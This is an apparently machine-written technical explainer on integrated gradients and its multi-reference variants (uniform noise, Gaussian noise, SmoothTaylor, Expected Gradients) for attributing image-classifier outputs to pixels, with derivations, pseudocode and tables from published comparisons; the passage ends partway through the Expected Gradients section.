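# Integrated Gradients with Many References: IG-Uniform, IG-SG, IG-SQ, Expected Gradients and AGI on Image Classifiers

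## What does integrated gradients compute, and why use more than one reference?

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients (IG), a method for explaining the output of a neural network. For an image classifier, IG produces an attribution map, which gives every pixel a score that estimates how much it contributed to the output for one class. IG compares the image with a reference, a second image that represents an input with nothing in it. Many papers call this the baseline. IG then adds up the network's gradients along the path from the reference to the image.

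The map therefore depends on the reference, and no single image makes a good reference for every input. Five later methods combine results from many references. IG-Uniform takes its references from uniform noise, IG-SG and IG-SQ from Gaussian noise, Expected Gradients (EG) from the training images, and Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI) from adversarial examples. Adversarial examples are images altered just enough to make the classifier choose a wrong class.

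### The classifier and its gradient

An image classifier is a function. Its input is a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, one for each pixel and colour channel, so a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels has $n = 30{,}000$. Its output is one score per class, which makes a thousand scores for a network trained on the ImageNet photographs. The last layer first produces raw scores called logits, $z_1, z_2, \dots$, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

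$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

An attribution map explains the score of one class, $S_c(x)$, which can be either the logit or the probability of class $c$. Sundararajan and his co-authors define IG for a network whose output lies between 0 and 1, that is, for the probability. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) uses the logit instead, because the sigmoid (the two-class counterpart of softmax) flattens out near 0 and 1 and shrinks the gradients there. The choice also changes what an attribution means, because the probability of one class depends on every logit. With probabilities, a pixel can get a positive attribution for "dog" merely by lowering the logit for "wolf".

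The classifier does not determine a unique way to divide $S_c(x)$ among the pixels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the problem has one unknown per input feature but only one known quantity, the prediction, so infinitely many score vectors fit. Researchers narrow the choice by listing properties that a sensible attribution should have.

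The oldest gradient-based attribution method extends an idea from linear models. If $S_c(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$, the coefficient $w_i$ gives the effect of pixel $i$ on $S_c$. A deep network has no such coefficients, but its gradient $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$ gives the effect of small changes to pixel $i$. One backward pass computes the gradient for all pixels at once.

The gradient at an input can be zero even when the input affects the output. For example, the single-input network $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ outputs 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$, but its gradient at $x = 2$ is 0 because the function is flat above $x = 1$. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function, written as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, to show that the gradient violates a property they call sensitivity. This property requires that if the input and the reference differ in one feature and their outputs also differ,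 that feature gets a non-zero score.

The outputs of real classifiers flatten in the same way, which is called saturation. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, faded ImageNet photographs in from a reference image and plotted the output of Inception V4, a convolutional network, at each stage. The output for the correct class rose while the photograph was still faint, then barely changed. The gradient at the finished photograph is taken on the flat part of that curve, so it doesn't reflect the earlier rise.

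### Averaging the gradient along a line

IG collects the gradient over the whole climb. For an input $x$ and a reference $x'$, the score of pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The expression $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ describes a straight line between the two images. It is the reference at $\alpha = 0$, the input at $\alpha = 1$, and a blend of the two in between. The integral is the average gradient of the class score with respect to pixel $i$ over all these blends. The factor in front, $x_i - x'_i$, is the change in pixel $i$ from the reference to the input. It comes from using the chain rule to find how fast the score changes as $\alpha$ grows, since pixel $i$ changes at the rate $x_i - x'_i$.

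For $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ with input 2 and reference 0, the blends are the points $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so it averages 1/2. The distance from reference to input is 2, so IG gives $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, which equals the increase in the output.

A deep network has no formula that anyone could integrate by hand, so in practice a sum replaces the integral:

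$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each of the $m$ images in the sum is an interpolation point and needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. The compute these methods use is usually measured in backward passes, also called gradient evaluations. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points bring the sum within 5% of the integral for most of their networks, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500. The toy function shows why a few points may not be enough. With $m = 5$, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Only the first two lie on the slope, so the sum is 0.8 instead of 1. With $m = 21$, it is 0.95.

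### Completeness

In the toy example the score equalled the rise in the output. This holds in general. The scores of all pixels sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the reference, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = S_c(x) - S_c(x')$$

The proof takes one line. Write $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$ for the straight line; then

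$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x,x') = \int_0^1 \nabla S_c(\gamma(\alpha)) \cdot \gamma'(\alpha)\, d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha} S_c(\gamma(\alpha))\, d\alpha = S_c(x) - S_c(x')$$

The middle step uses the chain rule, and the last uses the fundamental theorem of calculus. The argument requires the gradient to exist almost everywhere on the line. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives a case where it does not. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the two inputs are equal at every point on the line, so the partial derivatives exist nowhere on it and IG is undefined.

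Completeness lets a user check the computation by comparing the sum of the scores with $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$ and taking more interpolation points if the gap is large. It also fixes what the scores mean. A pixel with a score of 0.2 is credited with 0.2 of the output's rise from the reference to the input, and a pixel with a negative score is credited with lowering the output. Sundararajan's group applied IG to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. In the image they show, the edges of the lesions scored positive and the interiors negative, and they concluded that the network attends to the boundary.

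Completeness does not determine how the total is divided among the pixels. Consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$, where the output is 1. With the reference $(0, 0)$, IG gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two along the entire line from the reference to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues note that Shapley and Shubik's method from economics would give each a score of 1/2, and they concede that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

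Changing the reference changes the scores just as drastically. From $(2, 0)$, where the output is also 0, the second input is smaller along the first half of the line and the first input is smaller along the second half, so the scores are −0.5 and 1.5. Both pairs of scores sum to 1 and so satisfy completeness, but they rank the two inputs in opposite order.

### What the reference stands for

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the reference by the way people assign blame, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. The reference is meant to represent the case without the cause, so every feature should be absent from it. For image classifiers, they recommend a black image.

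They set two conditions. First, the classifier's score at the reference should be near zero, since the pixel scores then sum to roughly $S_c(x)$ itself and a reader can forget about the reference. A low score is not enough, however. An adversarial example can have a zero score for "elephant" and still be a photograph of a microscope with a tiny perturbation, and features of the microscope would then leak into the map. So the reference should also carry no signal at all. (AGI later made adversarial examples its starting points on purpose, with a different account of what the scores mean.)

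The second condition does not settle which reference to use, because an image of random noise shows no object, just like a black image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced IG, acknowledges this and notes only that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. In *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, which introduced AGI, Pan, Li and Zhu (2021) ask why black should be preferred if white noise also conveys no signal, and whether that preference would hold on a harder task.

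The objection is easier to see in a medical example from Sturmfels and colleagues, where a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If the reference uses zero to represent "no information", a patient with a blood sugar of zero would match it exactly, and IG would give blood sugar no importance even though that reading is fatal.

It may be better to drop the idea that one reference is correct. *IG2* (2024), a later variant of the method, treats attribution as contrastive, identifying which features make the model output prediction A for this image rather than prediction B for the reference. On that reading, the two answers in the $\min(x_1, x_2)$ example are compatible because they answer different questions. But a user who only wants to know why the network predicted "dog" has no obvious B in mind, and the software will still compare against one.

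### Why no fixed image does the job

The blood sugar problem also occurs with pixels, because of the factor $x_i - x'_i$. If a pixel has the same value in the input and the reference, its score is zero, whatever the network does with that pixel. IG therefore gives black pixels a score of zero when the reference is black, and the same happens to white pixels with a white reference and grey pixels with a grey one. When Sturmfels et al. used IG to explain a photograph of a killer whale, the map did not highlight the black parts of the animal.

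Integrated gradients also shrinks the scores of pixels whose values are close to the reference. With a black reference and pixel values from 0 to 1, a white pixel of value 1 gets ten times the score of a dark pixel of value 0.1 if their average gradients are equal. Each colour channel is a separate input, so with a black reference a pure red pixel can get a nonzero score only from its red channel.

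This behaviour is reasonable when black means "absent", but not when black is evidence, as it surely is on the skin of a killer whale. Sturmfels and colleagues grant that nobody would want the method to highlight absent features. Showing the average gradient alone, without multiplying it by the difference between the input and the reference, would give black pixels a score, but the scores would no longer satisfy completeness.

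Other fixed rules build the reference from the input, and Sturmfels and colleagues explain what two of them assume. The maximum-distance reference is the valid image that lies farthest from the input in total absolute difference. Every dark pixel becomes fully bright and every bright pixel fully dark. Each pixel therefore differs from its reference by at least half the range, and none gets zero attribution just because it matches the reference. But the result is a two-tone negative of the photograph that still contains a good deal of information about the object, so it hardly represents absence.

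The blurred reference removes an image's detail, on the assumption that this removes its content. This fits human intuition about missing information fairly well. But a blurred pixel is a weighted average of its neighbours, so a pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes and gets a low score, while edges and fine texture get high scores. A smooth black flank would get low scores with this reference too.

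Which of these assumptions does the least harm seems to depend on the data. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) tested the same kinds of reference on five tabular datasets. They masked the features that each map ranked highest and measured how far the model's performance fell. Maximum-distance and uniform-noise references often barely beat random ones, if at all, although uniform noise had done well in the image tests of Sturmfels's group. No reference was best in every test. Their networks had only one hidden layer, so the results are weak evidence about deep image classifiers, but they do suggest that a reference that works well in one domain may work poorly in another.

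With practically every reference, IG also takes gradients at images that were not in the network's training data, because the blends along the line are images such as a photograph at a tenth of its brightness or one showing through static. Using more references does not remove this problem.

### Averaging over many references

A single image of random noise would avoid a blind spot that covers a whole colour, but here and there a noise pixel will match the input by chance, and the map will have holes in those places. The natural remedy is to draw several noise images and average the maps, and the same can be done with any supply of references. If $D$ is the distribution that supplies them, the score becomes

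$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')\big] \approx \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathrm{IG}_i\big(x, x'^{(r)}\big)$$

where $x'^{(1)}, \dots, x'^{(R)}$ are the references drawn. This also changes the meaning of absence. An absent pixel no longer has the value 0; it has an unknown value that follows $D$. As Sturmfels and colleagues admit, the user who no longer has to choose a reference now has to choose a distribution.

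More references also require more computation, because one map takes $R \times K$ gradient evaluations with $K$ interpolation points for each of $R$ references. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) wanted to compute attributions at every step of training and considered this prohibitive. In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, they devised EG to sample the same average with less computation.

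For a linear classifier, averaging over references does not fix the problem that IG gives zero to pixels that match the reference. The gradient is the constant $w_i$, so IG equals $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, and its average over references is $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}'_i)$, where $\bar{x}'_i$ is the mean value of the reference at that pixel. This is the same as using the mean image as a single reference. Under uniform noise that image is mid-grey, so mid-grey pixels score zero.

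A deep network escapes this only because its gradients change with the reference. Writing $g_i$ for the average gradient along the line from a given reference, the score is

$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}'_i)\,\mathbb{E}[g_i] - \mathrm{Cov}(x'_i, g_i)$$

and the second term can be non-zero even where the first vanishes. So a pixel at the mean value can still score, but what it scores comes entirely from the network's curvature. The usual statement that many references remove the blindness is thus true of deep networks in general, with no promise about how much any particular pixel recovers.

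Two of the five methods depart from the plain average. IG-SQ squares the gradients, which discards their signs. AGI sums over its references, and it replaces the straight line with a curve $\gamma$ from the reference to the input, using the general form of the path integral:

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

On a straight line, $d\gamma_i/d\alpha$ is the constant $x_i - x'_i$, and the formula reduces to IG. On a curve, a pixel's value can change and then return to its starting point, so a pixel that matches the reference can still have a nonzero score, unlike in IG.

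Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Re-calibrating Feature Attributions for Model Interpretation*, compared all five methods on ImageNet and allowed each method 50 backward passes per image. The last column of the table shows how they divided these passes. For IG-SG and IG-SQ, the table follows their description, in which the noisy copies of the input serve as references. Other sources add the noise to the input and keep a separate reference.

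| Method | Source of the references | Path | What is sampled | References × interpolation points (Yang and colleagues, ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG-Uniform | Uniform noise over the valid pixel range | Straight line | Noise images | 10 × 5 |
| IG-SG | The input plus Gaussian noise | Straight line | Noise added to the input | 10 × 5 |
| IG-SQ | As IG-SG, with squared gradients | Straight line | Noise added to the input | 10 × 5 |
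| EG | Training images | Straight line | A training image together with a random position on its line | 50 × 1 |
| AGI | Adversarial examples, one for each chosen false class | Curve of steepest ascent towards the false class | False classes | 5 × 10 |

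## What happens when the references are random noise?

Random noise is a convenient source of references because a program can generate any number of noise images. IG-Uniform draws each pixel of the reference independently from the full range of valid values. IG-SG and IG-SQ use Gaussian noise centred on the image being explained. Each of these last two names refers to different calculations in different papers, and the resulting maps measure different things.

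### Uniform noise

IG-Uniform is the plain average from the previous section with noise images $u^{(r)}$ as the references, where $u_i^{(r)} \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0,1)$ when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues credit the method to Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, who compared uniform noise with other references in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. The practice is older. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) cites the public IG code for it.

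Averaging over noise references removes blindness to any one colour because no colour matches the references consistently. For a pixel of value $x_i$, the average distance to a uniform reference is $\tfrac12\big(x_i^2 + (1-x_i)^2\big)$, which is 1/2 for black and white and 1/4 for mid-grey. A single noise image leaves many values with little attribution, since roughly one in ten lies within 0.05 of its reference, but the same value is unlikely to be that close in most of ten draws.

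A black reference missed the killer whale's black flank, but uniform noise can give it attribution. If brightening a pixel there would lower the "killer whale" score, the pixel's gradient is negative. The difference $x_i - u_i$ also averages −0.5 under uniform noise, so the pixel gets a positive attribution. For a mid-grey pixel, the difference averages zero, which leaves only the covariance term from the previous section. IG-Uniform therefore doesn't completely ignore any one colour, but it is less sensitive to pixels in the middle of the range.

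### Two calculations called IG-SG

SmoothGrad began as a repair for plain gradient maps. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, plotted the gradient at one pixel while they changed an image by an amount too small for a person to notice. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the gradient swung widely. They concluded that a local average of gradients should mean more than the gradient at one point. Their method adds Gaussian noise to the image, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

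$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} M\big(x + \varepsilon^{(r)}\big), \qquad \varepsilon_i^{(r)} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

When $M$ is the gradient, this average estimates the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[S_c(x+\varepsilon)]$, the class score after a Gaussian blur over the space of images.

Smilkov and colleagues note that the same procedure can be used with any gradient-based method, and they show examples with IG. In these examples, the noisy copy replaces the input and the reference $b$ stays fixed, but they don't say which reference they use. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) follows the same scheme with a black image as the reference.

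Yang and colleagues describe a different calculation under the name IG-SG. The input stays clean, and its noisy copies serve as the references. They cite Smilkov's group for this, but Sturmfels and colleagues are the closer origin: they took the Gaussian distribution from SmoothGrad and proposed it as a source of references for IG. In formulas, the two versions are

$$\text{noisy input:}\quad \frac{1}{R}\sum_r \mathrm{IG}_i\big(x+\varepsilon^{(r)},\, b\big) \qquad\qquad \text{noisy reference:}\quad \frac{1}{R}\sum_r \mathrm{IG}_i\big(x,\, x+\varepsilon^{(r)}\big)$$

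IG-SQ is also defined in two ways. Hooker's group computes a whole map for each noisy copy, squares each map and then averages them. They call this an unpublished variant of SmoothGrad and note that it is the default in the open-source SmoothGrad code. Yang and colleagues write that IG-SQ instead squares the gradients in the estimate of the integral.

| Source | What carries the noise | Reference | What the squared variant squares | Noise scale | Maps × interpolation points |
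|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smilkov and colleagues | The input | Fixed, not named | No squared variant | 10–20% of the pixel range (for gradient maps) | 50 noisy copies (for gradient maps) |
| Hooker and colleagues | The input | Black image | The whole map | Not stated | 15 × 25 |
| Sturmfels and colleagues | The reference | Noisy copies of the input | No squared variant | σ = 1 in their tests | 500 × 1 |
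| Yang and colleagues | The reference | Noisy copies of the input | The gradients | Not stated | 10 × 5 |

The last row follows the description in the paper by Yang's group. Their released code would settle what they ran, and it need not match the description in every detail. In pseudocode, with all operations applied pixel by pixel:

```
IG(input, reference, m, power = 1):
    total = 0
    for k = 1 to m:
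        point = reference + (k/m) * (input - reference)
        total = total + (gradient of S_c at point)^power
    return (input - reference) * total / m

For r = 1 to R, with noise u_r (uniform) or e_r (Gaussian),
average one of these over r:

IG-Uniform                  IG(x, u_r, m)
IG-SG, noisy input          IG(x + e_r, b, m)
IG-SG, noisy reference      IG(x, x + e_r, m)
IG-SQ, squared maps         IG(x + e_r, b, m)^2
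IG-SQ, squared gradients    IG(x, x + e_r, m, power = 2)
```

### Why noisy references cancel

The noisy-reference version has an odd property. Write the reference as $x' = x + \varepsilon$. The difference $x_i - x'_i$ is then $-\varepsilon_i$, and the images on the line are $x + t\varepsilon$, with $t$ running from 1 at the reference to 0 at the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x+\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x+t\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

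For small noise and a smooth class score, a Taylor expansion of the gradient around $x$ gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x+\varepsilon) \approx -\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i} \;-\; \frac12\sum_j \varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j\,\frac{\partial^2 S_c(x)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

The factor 1/2 comes from integrating $t$ from 0 to 1. Now average over the noise. The term with the gradient vanishes, because $\varepsilon_i$ is positive as often as it is negative. In the sum, the noise at different pixels is independent, so $\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$ averages to zero unless $i = j$, when it averages to $\sigma^2$. What remains is

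$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x+\varepsilon)\big] \approx -\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 S_c(x)}{\partial x_i^2}$$

So the signed average measures curvature. A pixel gets a positive score if the class score is at a local peak in that pixel's value, so that brightening and darkening the pixel lower the class score on average. If the class score rises at a constant rate as the pixel brightens, the pixel gets zero however steep the rise, so the whole map is zero for a linear classifier.

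Completeness leads to the same conclusion. The scores for one reference sum to $S_c(x) - S_c(x+\varepsilon)$, so on average their sum equals the drop in the class score caused by the noise. If the network still recognises the noisy photograph with full confidence, that sum is close to zero.

With few references, the cancellation is also far from complete. The average of $R$ noise values has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt R$, so the gradient term leaves an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt R$ times the gradient. Suppose a pixel has a gradient of 1 and a second derivative of −1, with $\sigma = 0.15$ and the ten references that Yang's group used. The expected score is 0.011, while the error has a standard deviation of 0.047, about four times as large. Reducing the error to the size of the score would take about 180 references.

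For such a pixel, the sign of the score is mostly random, but its size tends to grow with the size of the gradient. This is one reason a map of this kind could look better when it shows absolute values. Drawing the noise in pairs, $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$, would cancel the gradient term exactly and leave the curvature.

For small noise, the average of the noisy-input version is instead close to the ordinary map $\mathrm{IG}_i(x, b)$, with a correction proportional to $\sigma^2$. For a linear classifier, the noise averages out and leaves the ordinary score $w_i(x_i - b_i)$. This version is best understood as a smoothed form of IG with a single reference, and it still largely misses pixels that match that reference. If a pixel and its reference are both black, the pixel's score again comes only from curvature.

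### What squaring changes

Squaring stops positive and negative values from cancelling. If $A$ is the score of a pixel in one noisy map, then

$$\mathbb{E}[A^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[A]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(A)$$

In the squared maps that Hooker and colleagues used, a pixel can therefore score high either because its attribution is large on average or because that attribution varies a lot between noisy copies. The map does not show which, and it no longer shows whether the pixel raised or lowered the class score. VarGrad, a related method they also tested, keeps only the variance. The two methods give the same map when the average is zero, and Hooker's group reports that the average gradient seems small for many images. That similarity may explain why both methods did so well in their tests, but the group left open why either works.

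If the noisy copies are the references, squaring each whole map gives approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x+\varepsilon)^2\big] \approx \sigma^2\left(\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

This time the gradient term remains and dominates. The result is essentially a map of squared gradients at the input, so the path integral contributes little and the saturation problem that IG was supposed to solve comes back.

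Squaring only the gradients inside the integral, as Yang and colleagues describe it, does not prevent the cancellation at all. The factor $-\varepsilon_i$ in front still changes sign from one reference to the next. The same expansion as before gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\varepsilon_i\int_0^1\left(\frac{\partial S_c(x+t\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 dt\right] \approx -\sigma^2\,\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial^2 S_c(x)}{\partial x_i^2}$$

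This quantity is positive where the slope, whether upward or downward, gets shallower as the pixel gets brighter, and it is hard to see why that would be a useful measure of importance.

The published results suggest that Yang's group left the factor in front unsquared. The group reports frequent switches between positive and negative scores for all five methods, including IG-SQ, and in its VGG-16 example, the signed and absolute IG-SQ maps get different test scores. Squaring the whole map would have removed the negative scores and made the signed and absolute maps identical. This is an inference from printed figures, but if it is right, the strong results that Hooker's group obtained with squared maps may not carry over to the IG-SQ of the 2023 comparison.

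The toy function $\min(x, 1)$ from the previous section shows how much the versions differ. The table gives the expected scores at 0.5, where the function has a slope of 1, at 1, where it bends, and at 2, where it is flat. All scores use $\sigma = 0.15$, and methods that need a fixed reference use 0.

| Calculation | Input 0.5 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG without noise | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
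| IG-SG, noisy input | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| IG-SG, noisy reference | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Noisy input, squared maps | 0.27 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Noisy reference, squared maps | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Noisy reference, squared gradients | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The noisy-input versions give high scores wherever the output is high. With noisy references and no squaring, only the bend gets a score. Squaring the gradients changes nothing here because the slope is always 0 or 1.

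### SmoothTaylor

Goh and colleagues arrived at almost the same calculation from another direction. Their starting point is the first-order Taylor approximation of the class score around a nearby image $z$:

$$S_c(x) \approx S_c(z) + \sum_i (x_i - z_i)\,\frac{\partial S_c(z)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each term of the sum describes how far pixel $i$ accounts for the difference between $x$ and $z$. No single $z$ is obviously right, so they average over many, which they call roots:

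$$\mathrm{SmoothTaylor}_i(x) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big(x_i - z_i^{(r)}\big)\,\frac{\partial S_c(z^{(r)})}{\partial x_i}, \qquad z^{(r)} = x + \varepsilon^{(r)}$$

This is the noisy-reference version of IG-SG with one gradient per reference, taken at the reference instead of along the line. By the same derivation, its average is about $-\sigma^2\,\partial^2 S_c/\partial x_i^2$. This is twice the value for IG, because IG also averages in gradients from points nearer the input, which differ less from the gradient at the input. Goh et al. want roots whose class score nearly equals that of $x$, and argue that the method then loosely satisfies completeness. It does, but the pixel attributions then sum to nearly zero.

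The theorem that connects SmoothTaylor with SmoothGrad has a sign error. It multiplies the gradient by $\varepsilon$, where the definition gives $-\varepsilon$. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* has the same error in its formula for Gaussian references. The error doesn't affect the absolute maps that both papers display, but a signed map made from either formula would have its colours reversed.

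Goh's group tested SmoothTaylor on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each image into windows of 15 by 15 pixels and ranked the windows by average absolute score. They then replaced the top 30 windows one at a time with random pixels and recorded the class score as it fell. The perturbation area is the area under the resulting curve. They measured roughness by the differences between neighbouring pixels of the map at several scales. Lower is better for both measures. The table below shows their results for DenseNet121, a convolutional network. The numbers of gradient evaluations are calculated from their settings.

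| Method | Gradient evaluations | Perturbation area | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black reference | 50 | 23.63 | 1.52 |
| IG, 1 uniform reference | 50 | 21.51 | 1.62 |
| IG, 20 uniform references | 1,000 | 21.43 | 1.39 |
| SmoothTaylor, σ = 0.5, 10 roots | 10 | 21.74 | 1.55 |
| SmoothTaylor, σ = 0.5, 100 roots | 100 | 21.25 | 1.23 |
| SmoothTaylor, σ = 0.5, 200 roots | 200 | 21.13 | 1.16 |

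Nearly all of the improvement in the perturbation test came from replacing the black image with a single noise image. Adding nineteen more noise images made the map smoother but hardly changed which regions ranked highest. SmoothTaylor took a fraction of the computation of IG with uniform noise and did slightly better, though the results have no error bars.

The test fills the deleted windows with uniform noise, which may favour a method that also uses uniform noise to represent absence. It ranks windows by absolute scores, so it cannot show whether the signs in any of these maps are meaningful.

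### How much noise

Smilkov's group judged the noise scale by eye. On photographs of gazelles, noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave clean maps that kept the structure of the image, though the best level varied by image. They saw little change when they used more than 50 noisy copies.

Goh and colleagues explain why too little noise fails. A network built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through) divides the space of images into zones. Within each zone, its logits are linear functions of the pixels, so the gradient is constant there and jumps at the border. If the noise is so small that every noisy copy stays in the original image's zone, all the gradients are identical and averaging them changes nothing. Noisy references give a worse result, because the logit has no curvature inside a zone and the expected score is therefore zero.

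Too much noise causes a different problem, because the gradients then come from images that have little to do with the input. Goh's group varied the noise scale $\sigma$ for SmoothTaylor with 100 roots, on pixel values normalised for the network. On DenseNet121, the perturbation area was 23.90 at $\sigma = 0.01$, fell to 21.24 at 0.3 and rose to 23.54 at 2, about the same as IG with a black reference. On ResNet152, $\sigma = 2$ gave 24.48, clearly worse than IG with a black reference, which gave 22.87.

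Choosing $\sigma$ separately for each image brought the DenseNet121 figure down to 19.55. But the search picked the $\sigma$ with the best perturbation score for each image, so it optimised the same score that the test reports. The gain shows that the best scale differs between images, but it is weaker evidence of how good the maps are.

Gaussian noise is also unbounded, so it can push pixels outside their valid range. For a black pixel, half of all noise values push the brightness below zero, which is impossible in a real image. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats this as a separate source of error in SmoothGrad and reports that up to 12.62% of the noise has this effect.

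Sturmfels and colleagues truncate their Gaussian references to the valid pixel range. They remark that very wide noise then becomes uniform noise, which is true if the program redraws values that fall outside the range. If it instead clips them to the nearest valid value, very wide noise makes almost every pixel fully dark or fully bright.

Truncating the noise stops the gradient term from cancelling at black and white pixels. At a black pixel, the remaining noise is all positive and averages about $0.8\sigma$, so the pixel scores about $-0.8\sigma$ times its gradient. At a white pixel, the sign is reversed. A map made with truncated noise therefore measures slope for pixels at the ends of the brightness range and curvature for those in the middle.

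Smilkov's group conjectured that unstable gradients explain why noise makes maps look cleaner. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest another explanation. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are nearly identical, so a network can rely on one and ignore the rest. Independent noise at each pixel destroys that redundancy and may spread the credit over the whole group. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes a general theory of why adding noise makes maps less noisy. The explanations are compatible, and the zones of a ReLU network give some support to the one based on unstable gradients.

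### Noise images and the training data

The main objection to uniform noise is that classifiers learn nothing about it in training, so their output on it is an accidental by-product of that training. Goh and colleagues call a uniform noise image an unseen outlier and argue that explanations relative to it are no more meaningful than those relative to black. They suspect that IG's design is flawed because it needs a reference that suits every input and stays close to the data, and such an image may not exist.

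In their own perturbation test, however, uniform noise clearly beat a black reference, so an unfamiliar reference can evidently still produce a useful ranking. It is less clear that the sizes of the scores mean much, because they depend on the network's output for images on which there is no reason to trust it.

Gaussian noise centred on the input keeps the references close to a real photograph, but at 10% to 20% noise, a photograph of a gazelle still shows a gazelle. Such a reference cannot represent the absence of the animal, and it fails both conditions that Sundararajan and colleagues set for a reference, a class score near zero and no signal. More noise would hide the gazelle, but the references would again be unfamiliar to the network. Noise alone probably cannot produce a reference that is both free of the object and familiar to the network.

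Some later methods try to avoid this problem. In *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues question engineered reference images because the choice of image can affect the scores, so they draw their references from training images that the network treats much like the input. *Self-guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (2026) drops the reference and uses random perturbations only to find a path along which the network's confidence falls.

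## What happens when the references are training images?

Expected Gradients (EG) takes its references from the classifier's training images. Unlike noise, these are inputs the network was trained on, but they are full of objects. Erion and colleagues accept this because they don't require a reference to be free of content. Instead, they represent not knowing a pixel's value by averaging over the values it takes in the data.

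### From two integrals to one average

Let $p_D$ be the density of the training images. EG averages IG over that density, which takes one integral over references and another over positions on the line:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \int \left((x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha\right) p_D(x')\, dx'$$

The factor $x_i - x'_i$ does not depend on $\alpha$, so it can move inside the inner integral. A random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has density 1 on that interval, so the inner integral is an average over a random $\alpha$. The outer integral is an average over a random reference. Together they make a single expectation:

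$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Sampling can estimate this expectation directly. With all operations applied pixel by pixel, the procedure is:

```
EG(x, R):
    total = 0
    repeat R times:
        ref   = a random training image
        a     = a random number between 0 and 1
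        point = ref + a * (x - ref)
        total = total + (x - ref) * (gradient of S_c at point)
    return total / R
```

Each pass through the loop draws a new reference and evaluates one gradient. The estimate has no systematic error for any value of $R$, whereas IG's sum has one that repeating the calculation cannot reduce.

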